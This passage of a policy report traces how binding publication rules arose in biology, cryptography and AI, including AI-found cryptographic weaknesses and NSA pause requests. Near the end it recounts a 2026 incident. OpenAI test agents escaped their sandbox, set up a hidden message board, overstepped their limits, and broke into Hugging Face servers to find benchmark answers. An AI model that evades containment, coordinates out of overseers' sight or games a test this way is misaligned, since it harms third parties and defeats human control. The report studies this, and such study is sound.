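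The Dutch licence is the clearest case in this history of a binding rule on publication. It had legal force, an office could refuse to grant it, and scientists who published without one when it was required could go to prison. But van der Bruggen thought a scientist could in principle publish the same findings in a Dutch journal without a licence, although readers abroad would have them within minutes. Nobody had a sensible answer for how the rule applied to conference talks or emails, and Fouchier had already announced his first results in Malta.

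Voluntary guidance had not prevented the dispute. A biosecurity code of conduct for scientists had existed in the Netherlands since 2007, and Fouchier, who had sat on its advisory board, was convinced that his experiment complied with it. Van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, said it could make people think about the issues but could not determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences later proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying that its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

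### How the 2012 policy worked

On 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB began its second review, the government issued the US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). This gave federal agencies a standard way to find worrying projects among those they paid for. The method combined two lists. The first had 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The second had seven effects that an experiment might have:

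1. making the agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that has died out.

The government based this list on the Fink committee's, but dropped weapons-making and added the last two items.

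A project came under review only if it matched both lists. An experiment to make Ebola virus spread more easily would match both, while an ordinary study of how Ebola damages the liver would match only the first. Reviewers then assessed whether the project was dual-use research of concern, meaning that someone could directly misapply its results to pose a significant threat.

At first the funding agencies reviewed projects themselves. A second policy, issued in September 2014, moved the first review to universities and other institutions and gave them a year to prepare, according to the University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background*. Researchers who worked with any of the 15 agents had to refer a project to a committee at their institution if it might have one of the seven effects. If the committee judged the project to be of concern, it wrote a risk-reduction plan, which the funding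 agency had to approve.

The two lists made the rule easy to apply, since a researcher could usually tell within minutes whether a project might be covered. But they left obvious gaps. The 2001 mousepox experiment, which did much to start the debate, would not have required review because mousepox was not one of the 15 agents. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not on the list either.

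The 2012 policy added little on publication. If other precautions could not reduce the risk enough, the funding agency could classify the research as secret, stop funding it, or ask the authors to redact their paper voluntarily. Classification would have been binding, but it is a drastic step for work in an open university laboratory, and the government did not classify the H5N1 papers.

### From a pause to a ban

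The government soon went beyond review. On 17 October 2014, after accidents in several federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause applied to projects intended to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. The government also asked scientists already doing such experiments to stop voluntarily. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long wanted stricter controls, called this "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

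NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after the government set up a separate review for experiments that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In May 2024 the government merged this review with its policies on dual-use research and widened the list of agents. Universities had a year to prepare for the new policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

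The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, keeps the seven effects from 2012 but drops the list of agents and covers any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can cause harm. No federal agency may fund an experiment that could seriously damage society and either seeks one of the seven effects or has a substantial risk of producing it. An experiment that merely might fit this description can go ahead only after a single national review board has recommended it.

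Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposal falls into either group, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that say it falls into neither. If an experiment unexpectedly falls into one of the groups, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise and report it, both the researcher and the institution can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees.

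The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, thought the wording was so unclear that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to scare people away from infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

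Lipsitch's objection carries the most weight because he supports strict controls. The new definition would probably catch the mousepox experiment, which the old lists missed. But a researcher could check the old lists without help, while applying the new definition requires forecasting harm to society. The policy also lets reviewers weigh the benefits of research that might lead to medicines, but it doesn't define how much benefit would be enough. Whoever writes a rule for machine learning will face the same choice between a list that goes out of date quickly and a definition that nobody can apply with confidence.

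### Experiments and papers

These rules bind American biologists fairly tightly when they plan a federally funded experiment, and much less tightly when they write it up. The 2026 policy lists what funding agencies must refuse to pay for, but it only advises journals to consider setting up a review procedure for potentially dangerous work. Under the policy, editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review, and journals face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

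A grant can still restrict a paper indirectly. If the national board approves a project, the researcher has to follow an agreed plan for reducing its risks, which may require warning a journal before submitting a manuscript or limiting what information is shared in other ways. Because the plan is a condition of funding, breaking it carries the same penalties as breaking the rest of the policy. This is the nearest thing to a binding publication rule in American biology outside classified research, but it applies only to individual projects that the board has already judged acceptable.

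Journals' own reviews have rarely stopped anything. Rappert found that the American Society for Microbiology's journals received 16,000 manuscripts after the editors' agreement of 2003 and sent only three to an extra security review. Nature's publisher received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, identified 28 (about one in 2,600) as having dual-use potential, and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, had flagged three grant applications by the end of 2006 and judged none too dangerous.

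These numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare, in which case a review system would barely burden most scientists. Rappert was more suspicious, because the United States had put billions of dollars into biodefence research after 2001, much of it on the kind of work that ought to raise concern, yet people kept citing the same few experiments. Many scientists were also unaware that others could misuse their results, and an author who does not see a danger will not report it. McMillan and Abelson, for example, had not seen in 1940 what their paper on element 93 meant for the bomb. The figures alone cannot show how many such papers the journals missed.

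The bigger gap is in the oversight of privately funded research. The government acknowledges in the 2026 policy that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. A university that receives federal life-science funding must also look for such research in its privately funded projects and report it every year. A company or foundation laboratory with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although refusing could count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. Separate laws apply to everyone in the United States who keeps certain dangerous pathogens, but they mainly control access to the organisms and how people handle them.

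Biology's system therefore depends on public money and physical samples, which officials can withhold or inspect. Much of the leading work in AI needs neither a federal grant nor a dangerous organism. Even where the two fields meet, the 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved. Otherwise, the policy applies once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory.

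## How have cryptography and computer security handled dangerous findings?

Cryptographers design and break the codes that keep information secret. Like many machine-learning researchers, and unlike biologists, they can do important work with little more than a computer. The US government has twice asked them to hold back results although no law required it, around 1980 and in late 2026. Between those requests, people who look for flaws in software developed a custom called coordinated disclosure, which many follow although few countries require it.

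### The dispute of 1977–81

Until the mid-1970s, most American experts in cryptography worked in secret for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. Then university researchers began to publish. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. RSA still protects much of the internet.

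In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' professional society that published much of the cryptography research and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that authors who sent papers abroad or presented them to foreigners might be breaking arms export regulations, which treated encryption equipment and technical information about it as munitions. Meyer did not mention his employer, and the NSA said he had written on his own initiative.

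The IEEE left authors to make sure they were obeying the law. MIT temporarily stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper. Stanford's lawyers thought Hellman could safely speak at Cornell but were less sure they could protect his students, so he presented the students' work while they stood beside him. The government prosecuted nobody, but the letter still slowed several researchers because they couldn't tell from the regulations whether an academic paper counted as an export.

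The government also had a more direct power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. In April 1978 the government sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. Both went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within the year. The orders were binding, but they applied only to people who wanted patents, so an academic who only published a paper would not have received one.

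Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, wanted broader control over cryptography research. In interviews and speeches, which were unusual for someone in his job, he argued that open research could lead foreign governments to improve their codes or expose weaknesses in American ones. He told the journal *Science* that he would like the NSA to have the kind of authority over cryptography that the government already had over atomic energy research. That would have made cryptographic results secret as soon as someone produced them, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear data.

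In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary pre-publication review. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts and tell them if it wanted anything changed or left out, explaining why as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could take the dispute to a small advisory committee with members from outside the agency, and could still publish regardless of the committee's advice. Davida dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would damage research that businesses and private citizens needed.

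Some cryptographers submitted papers, and the NSA rarely asked for changes, but the scheme faded during the 1980s. Its only benefit to authors was some protection from legal trouble, and staying out carried no penalty. Cryptographers had meanwhile founded their own international association, which held conferences in America and Europe and accepted papers without requiring NSA review. By 1989, the agency could do little to keep a paper from the public. That year, Xerox consulted it about a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the students from the Cornell conference. The NSA objected and Xerox held the paper back, but a reviewer who already had a copy gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

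Gregory Breit's committee on uranium papers had no legal powers in 1940 either, but war was approaching and the journals' editors supported it. The NSA relied on authors to submit their papers voluntarily. It also had a conflict of interest, since its staff both protected American communications and broke into foreign ones, and an author could not tell which of those jobs had prompted an objection. In the 1990s the government concentrated on restricting exports of encryption software, which led to court cases over whether computer code counts as speech.

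### How coordinated disclosure works

Software companies used to ignore many reports of security flaws, or threaten the people who sent them. Some researchers responded by publishing every flaw at once, which forced companies to act but also told criminals how to attack. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between these practices:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company or group that maintains the product.
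2. They agree on a date for publication, or the finder sets one.
3. The maintainer writes a fix, usually called a patch, and sends it to users.
4. The finder publishes the details, and the maintainer credits the finder by name.

Security researchers use the threat of publication to make companies fix flaws by a deadline, whereas the rules in nuclear physics punished publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and companies, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the company issues a patch in that time, the team waits another 30 days before giving details, so that users can install it.

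People who find security flaws have good reasons to accept a delay before publishing them. They lose at most a few months, and afterwards they can give a conference talk, put the discovery on their CV and often collect a reward from the company. They also know the flaw will soon stop being dangerous, because somebody owns the product and can repair it. So the custom of waiting holds in most countries without a law requiring it.

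China has had a binding publication rule since September 2021. Its regulations bar people from publishing a security flaw before the maintainer has a patch, unless the authorities agree. Companies must also report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, so the state learns of flaws that it could exploit before anyone fixes them.

Coordinated disclosure works less well when many organizations have to fix the same flaw. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found such a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, which almost every network uses. Several large companies secretly prepared patches and released them on the same day in July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw for a month, but the details leaked within about two weeks, before many networks had installed the patches.

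Some problems in AI fit this pattern. If someone finds wording that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, the company that runs the chatbot can change it. But if the company has released the model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot repair the copies people already have. Other harms, such as the fake news that OpenAI feared from GPT-2, cannot be patched.

### HAWK and AES, July 2026

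A flaw in the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm is harder to deal with than a programming mistake, because every product that uses the algorithm has the flaw. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that exploit such flaws, which its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with little human help (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

The first was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer verify the source of a message or website. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards. NIST wanted schemes that could resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and similar methods if anyone builds a large enough one. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. In 60 hours, the model found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's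 mathematics that lets an attacker search for the secret key much faster. For the smallest version of HAWK, the work fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The most basic version of AES scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. The model made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the encrypted form of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing, which is impossible in practice.

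Anthropic followed the steps of coordinated disclosure. It told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of both papers to the US government and to companies. On 28 July it released full descriptions of the attacks and alerted NIST's public mailing list at the same time. Disclosure was easy because Anthropic could notify HAWK's designers, HAWK had no users, and the AES attack threatened nobody.

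The model discovered the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Anyone who wants to report dangerous results from AI will face the same delay, and will have to decide whom to trust with an unverified attack in the meantime. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system that people were using, and thought universities, governments and industry should answer this together.

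### Findings that stayed secret

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. AI companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately about the subject since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

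In November Anthropic handled a separate set of results, on lattices, much as it had handled HAWK. Lattices are the grid-like mathematical structures behind NIST's main new standards for resisting quantum computers. The company sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. By then the cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the launch amid online speculation that AI had broken a major code. CIRG's 21 members serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break. Like the study group of 1981, CIRG has no power to stop anyone from publishing, but unlike that group it has no link to the NSA.

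CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained why publication was safe. Against the current standards, the new method would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best older attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's ability to carry out. The method mattered because it showed that longer keys would add less security than experts had believed. The group expected others to improve the attack and advised people to keep moving to the new standards, choosing the highest security level they could.

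Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices issued their own warning in a joint statement. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The offices did not name the weak systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they urged industry to upgrade quickly.

Many people assumed that the warning was about the lattice papers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the two, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, thought the connection was unclear, partly because the NSA referred to several companies and left its advice on lattice standards unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI settled the matter on 5 December by stating that the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to the lattice research. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would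 not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

People still guessed despite the secrecy, and Soghoian (2026) collected the clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which methods the NSA had told its contractors to remove. He inferred that someone might have found a way to attack a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography with ordinary computers. This type of cryptography does much the same job as RSA with shorter keys. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such system, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that is faster than the designers intended, even if it would take too much computing power to run in practice. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough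 computing power.

If Valsorda guessed correctly, the NSA's security advice also showed attackers where to look. Officials could have hidden more by issuing no warning, but then fewer people would have replaced the weak systems.

### Conflicting accounts of the pause

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarised the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* and noted that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it. On 6 December Reuters reported that the agency had asked Google too, and Geo News reprinted that story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

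All the press accounts rely at least partly on unnamed sources, and they differ on important points.

| Account | Which companies paused? | When? | Who asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times*, as summarised by Faisal | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | The request came "weeks ago" | The NSA |
| Joint statement published by Anthropic | The companies do not mention a pause | No date | They mention consulting the government on disclosure, but no request to pause |
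| VandeHei | Unclear whether all the companies complied | No date for the pause | The Trump administration |
| Reuters, as carried by Geo News | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Anthropic in October, according to one source; Google in November; OpenAI "recently" | The NSA |

Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, retold the Reuters story but gave inconsistent dates. He wrote that the pauses came in October and November, but that the order to stop came only in the week of the public warning. Reuters' dates make more sense, since companies could hardly have paused at the NSA's request before receiving it.

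Even so, it is unclear what "pause" meant. Anthropic sent out its lattice results in mid-November and published them at the end of the month, when, according to Reuters' source, its cryptography research was on hold. The company may have finished the lattice work before the pause, the pause may have covered only attacks on systems in use, or the source may have overstated it.

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering requiring people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency also wanted a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI, and limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find cryptographic weaknesses. It had shared its proposals with the companies. Reuters could not find out whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce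 them.

### Reasons for and against holding back

The government has not publicly explained why it wanted a pause, but it has explained why the findings worry it. The NSA and its partners expect criminals and foreign adversaries to use AI against encryption too. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a fix in a few years will not protect messages intercepted today. VandeHei added that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. The risk of theft is the best argument for pausing research as well as publication, because unpublished results can still be stolen.

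OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that government officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer and co-founder of the encryption company Duality Technologies, opposed slowing the work down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued that cryptography becomes stronger when people test it. She favoured careful disclosure but thought adversaries would make similar discoveries even if American companies stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, which suggests that they were less happy about a pause than Altman's remarks imply.

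Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, made the same point to Reuters, saying "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." In his own article he was more concerned about secrecy. NIST had published a single short statement that named no weak methods, and he understood that cryptographers who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. If they spoke, they risked losing access to the biggest news in their field. He feared that frightened organisations would rush to replace their encryption and cause failures that a planned change would avoid. The warning had already shaken financial markets. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value, according to Wheatley.

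Soghoian also distrusted the NSA, for the same reason that authors had in the 1980s. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots," he told Reuters. If the agency had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, he wrote, it had deprived everyone else of years to prepare. No public evidence shows that it knew. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian thought the procedure favoured secrecy and probably did not cover weaknesses in mathematics. A right to a first look could therefore give each new discovery to an agency with a reason to keep it secret and no clear duty to tell anyone.

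The timing also counts against a long pause. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI, which are moving unusually fast, expect to finish replacing their own encryption only in the first half of 2027. If the 90-day estimate is right, others could find the same weaknesses well before most organisations are safe. During a long pause, American researchers would learn little more about which systems to replace first.

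The case for withholding the methods is stronger. Defenders need to know which systems are vulnerable, but they can replace those systems without knowing the details of the attack. A rival who knows only that a weakness exists still has to find it. But the companies have not said when they will publish. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the publication date depends on when the patch is ready. Here the equivalent of a patch is a change to almost every computer on the internet, which will take years and may never be complete. The finders may also lose some credit, because the two companies are keeping their discovery dates secret and outsiders cannot tell which of them was first. By contrast, the physicists who discovered plutonium had the *Physical Review* record the date they submitted their papers.

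### Is there now a binding rule?

As of early December 2026, the arrangements for AI cryptography research pass none of the three tests for a binding, field-wide rule.

The first test requires a stated rule that defines its scope. The NSA has drafted one but not published it, and the known phrases, "sensitive" work and "significant" findings, leave a lot to interpretation. Cryptography is at least easier to define than machine learning as a whole. Researchers usually know when they are attacking a code, and a list of widely used codes would be short. The difficult cases would be general advances in mathematics that turn out to help code-breakers, as research on factoring large numbers might.

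No body has clear authority over everyone in the field either. The Commerce Department has traditionally policed exports of American encryption, and Reuters pointed out that officials have rarely used security clearances to restrict theoretical science. The reported proposals concern AI companies, so it is unclear whether they would affect a university mathematician who subscribes to a commercial model. They would affect many of the companies' foreign employees, who might need exemptions to continue their work. One source told Reuters that the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who would then be unable to read it.

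No one has announced a penalty either, but the companies may feel that they cannot refuse. VandeHei reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after the NSA examined them, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next product has a strong reason to agree when officials ask for a pause. The cryptographers who received the Study Group's invitation in 1981 had no such reason to comply, and many ignored it.

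The NSA also has far fewer people to persuade this time, because only a handful of companies have the most capable models. That number of people could grow quickly, since each of the attacks Anthropic published in July cost about $100,000 at the prices it charges customers, which a well-funded university group could pay. The companies are therefore adding safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These could stop an outside researcher long before there is a paper to review, unless the researcher has another model that is good enough.

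## Do binding controls come only after a shock?

American law made nuclear research secret the year after the atomic bombings of Japan, and US officials began to worry about biology papers after the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases suggest that a field gets binding rules only after something has gone badly wrong. AI had a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test. Politicians responded with proposals about models and how companies test them, but did not address the publication of research.

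### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, as part of a theory of how governments adopt new policies. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) summarise the theory in *During Disaster*. Officials must see a problem, someone must have a proposal to address it, and the politics must favour action, which depends on who holds power, what interest groups want and the public mood. When all three conditions are met, advocates have a short time to get a rule adopted. A focusing event such as a disaster helps by making officials notice the problem. Statistics and reviews of existing programmes can do that too, but often they are not enough.

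Kingdon also counted powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events, which Birkland (2018) considers too broad. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, had offered a stricter definition in 1997. A potential focusing event, on his account:

- is sudden and relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals that harm is possible;
- concentrates the harm on a particular place or group;
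- becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

He called such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much they will change what governments discuss. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up spills, according to the book distributor Woodslane's description of Birkland's *After Disaster*. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. School shootings get a lot of attention in the United States but seldom change policy, because each side heavily promotes its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that a single event rarely leads to a new policy, and that repeated experience of the same problem does so more often.

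If Kingdon is right, a shock should lead to a rule when a proposal is ready and politicians want to act, but usually not otherwise. A shock that met both conditions and produced no rule would count against his theory. The claim that binding controls come *only* after a shock is stronger than Kingdon's, and a single binding control adopted without one would refute it.

### Triggers and rules in other fields

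| Field and trigger | Years from trigger to rule | Who had a proposal ready | What the rule covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics: war in Europe, September 1939 | Under 1 | Szilard, then Breit | Papers on fission, by voluntary agreement |
| Nuclear physics: atomic bombings, August 1945 | 1 | The army, which already ran wartime secrecy | Data on nuclear weapons and fissionable material, including in papers |
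| Genetic engineering: no accident, but a warning letter from scientists, July 1974 | 2 | Berg's group | Experiments at institutions with NIH money |
| Cryptography: no disaster, but new university research from 1976 | 5 | The NSA | Papers, by voluntary agreement |
| Biology: anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | Under 1 | People who already wanted tighter control of pathogens | Holding and handling dangerous organisms |
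| Biology: H5N1 results, September 2011 (United States) | Under 1 | The NSABB, which had made a proposal in 2007 | Federally funded experiments |
| Biology: H5N1 results, September 2011 (Netherlands) | Under 1 | The government, using existing export rules | Sending a manuscript abroad |
| Biology: accidents in federal laboratories, 2014 | Under 1 | Critics such as Lipsitch | New federal funding for some virus experiments |

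Genetic engineering refutes the strong claim that binding controls come only after a shock. Biologists asked for rules and got them although no altered bacterium had hurt anyone. Berg's letter could count as a focusing event, since Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible harm. But scientists often publish alarming letters, and if every one counts as a shock, almost any rule will have followed one.

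The narrower claim that binding rules *on publication* need a shock is only slightly better supported. The Atomic Energy Act fits it well. But Dutch officials required the export licence under an existing rule, after an announcement that had harmed nobody. China's ban on publishing unpatched security flaws, in force since 2021, has no obvious trigger. The anthrax letters led to strict controls on organisms but only to voluntary promises from journal editors.

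Most of the rules in the table came within a year or two of whatever prompted them, while by 2026 the AI field had been discussing publication norms for seven years, since GPT-2. This is also evidence against the Partnership on AI's suggestion that other fields just had longer to work out their practices.

This evidence is weak. There are only a few cases, and historians know about them because something happened, so a field that had a scare but made no rule is less likely to appear in a table like this one. The measured delay also depends heavily on which event is counted as the trigger. Counting from the discovery of fission in December 1938, nuclear secrecy took more than seven years instead of one. The cases are also not independent, because the American policy of 2012 built on the Fink report, which followed the anthrax letters.

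Birkland's criteria let researchers identify a potential shock first and then check whether a rule follows, which helps them avoid calling an event a shock only once a rule has followed it. Many commentators called the COVID-19 pandemic a focusing event, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it did not meet the classic definition, partly because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

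The July 2026 incident meets those criteria. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The set included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran inside virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

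The isolation had already failed during training. In May, agents found they could leave notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages, and then found they could reach the internet through it. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a later security problem on the server did not grasp what it meant. They rebuilt the server in early July, which incidentally wiped the agents' message board. The agents had made a new one by 8 July.

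Agents stuck on ExploitGym problems then looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found passwords and access keys that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed online. Over the next two days agents combined these with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They reached 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

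Chris Painter, who heads METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that of about 10,000 agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI system had broken in, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It later called the incident a "warning shot". In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If repeated experience changes policy, the conditions for a change were unusually good.

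### What followed

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House of Representatives had a bill ready (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). According to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026), it would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. In September, two other representatives proposed security standards for AI agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) linked that proposal to the break-in.

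On 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its full findings, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations responded with an open letter warning that the world had only months to prepare for attacks by hackers using AI. They asked every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses, governments to fund and coordinate defence, and AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* described the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents as background to the letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* pointed out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Berg's 1974 letter, by contrast, had named experiments to postpone.

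The most substantial bill, from Democratic Senator Mark Warner, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, which any one senator can prevent. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that it gave the board too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz said he was working on his own bill.

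That same day President Trump published an accord with six AI companies, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described as a set of voluntary commitments. Asked why people should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." In early December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for parts of the accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards were due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord was still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

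Kingdon's theory explains this outcome fairly well. Officials had noticed the problem and several proposals were ready, but the politics did not favour a law. Reporters had described this obstacle before the bill failed. Two weeks before Cruz objected, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation, while PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described "political intransigence" in Washington. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

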